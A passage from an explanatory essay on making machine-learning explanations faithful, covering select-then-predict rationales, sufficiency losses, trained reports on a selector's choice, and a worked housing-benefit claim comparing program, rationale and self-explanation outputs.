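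L_pred is the ordinary prediction error on the full text. L_faith is high if replacing the unselected words changes the network's label. L_card is the sum of the word scores, which discourages long selections. The constants λ and ξ balance the three terms. Raising ξ gives shorter selections, but they preserve the label less often.

The design guarantees very little here, since the label comes from the full text and the two outputs share most of the network. The network learns to make the selection *sufficient*, meaning that the selection alone leads to the same label. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the selections contained 39 per cent of the words, and replacing the rest with a blank marker left the label unchanged in 95.9 per cent of cases.

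A system could check the remaining cases as they arise. With blank markers, it only has to run the network once more on the selected words and warn the user if the label changes. This tests whether the learned property holds for that one input. But as with predict-select-verify, the network may have reached the label from other words the first time. Bassan and colleagues call the second term a "faithfulness loss", although it measures something narrower than faithfulness as generally defined for explanations.

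The check is also much harder for stricter kinds of sufficiency. For photographs, Bassan and colleagues wanted selections that preserve the label under every small change to the hidden pixels. Proving this for a single selection is computationally hard, so they searched for changes that would alter the label. On the ImageNet photo collection, the selections contained under half a per cent of the image, and the search found no such change in 80.9 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

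### Training the first stage to report its choice

A two-stage system could keep its guarantee and add a trained report on the first stage:

r = f(x), y = g(r), z = h(x, r)

The new output z is a statement of why the selector chose these words, or why the translator wrote this program. The answer y still depends only on r, the words or program, so the design still guarantees that r is a faithful explanation of y. The model has to learn to make z faithful to the choice of r, and z can be wrong without affecting the answer.

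The reward that Cheah and colleagues used could be adapted to check whether a change to the input alters the rationale. In the film example, replacing "French" with "German" changes the kept word from "clever" to "slow", so a faithful report would include the film's nationality. For patients with chest pain, it would include the troponin level. This test can also detect influences on the rationale that leave the answer unchanged, which a test on answers alone would miss.

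Programs need a more careful comparison, because two programs can differ in variable names and still compute the same thing. The test would have to compare the programs' facts and conditions, or their outputs for a range of values.

Li and colleagues' method comes closest to this, since it trains a network to predict how removing part of an input changes another network's output. That output could be a rationale or a program, but they tested only multiple-choice answers. If reports on a selector were about as accurate as these predictions, roughly one in six would be wrong.

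### A benefits claim

Suppose a housing benefit is open to people with a monthly income of up to 1,200 euros and savings of up to 10,000. A claimant writes that she earns 1,150 euros and has 10,400 in the bank, of which 600 belongs to her daughter. The rules exclude a child's money, so she qualifies, but the agency's system refuses the claim.

If the system writes a program, she might receive this:

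```python
income = 1150
savings = 10400
eligible = income <= 1200 and savings <= 10000
```

She can compare the two limits with the published rules and the two amounts with her letter. The second line is wrong because it includes her daughter's money. She can work out by hand that correcting the amount to 9,800 makes the last line give `True`, and she can name the exact mistake in her appeal. The agency could make such programs safer by writing the last line itself and leaving only the amounts to the translator.

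A select-then-predict system might return the words "10,400 in the bank, of which 600 belongs to my daughter". She could confirm that the predictor had received the remark about her daughter, but she couldn't tell whether it had subtracted the 600 euros or what limit it had applied.

A general model trained to explain itself might write that her savings are over the limit. She can check whether that would be a valid reason for refusal, and find that it isn't, but she can't check whether the model based its decision on it. But the explanation might mention something that neither a program nor a rationale would show, such as that the model gave her remark less weight because of her postcode. If it doesn't mention the postcode, she could learn from the agency's test results how often such explanations leave out that kind of influence, if the agency had tested for it.

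The program also doesn't show why the translator counted the 600 euros. The translator read her whole letter, and it might have subtracted the money for someone with a different address. A translator trained to explain its output might report that it counted the money because the account is in her name. She would then know which document to send, although she couldn't be sure that the explanation was true. With either design, someone would have to change the postcode in her letter and run the whole system again to find out whether her address mattered.
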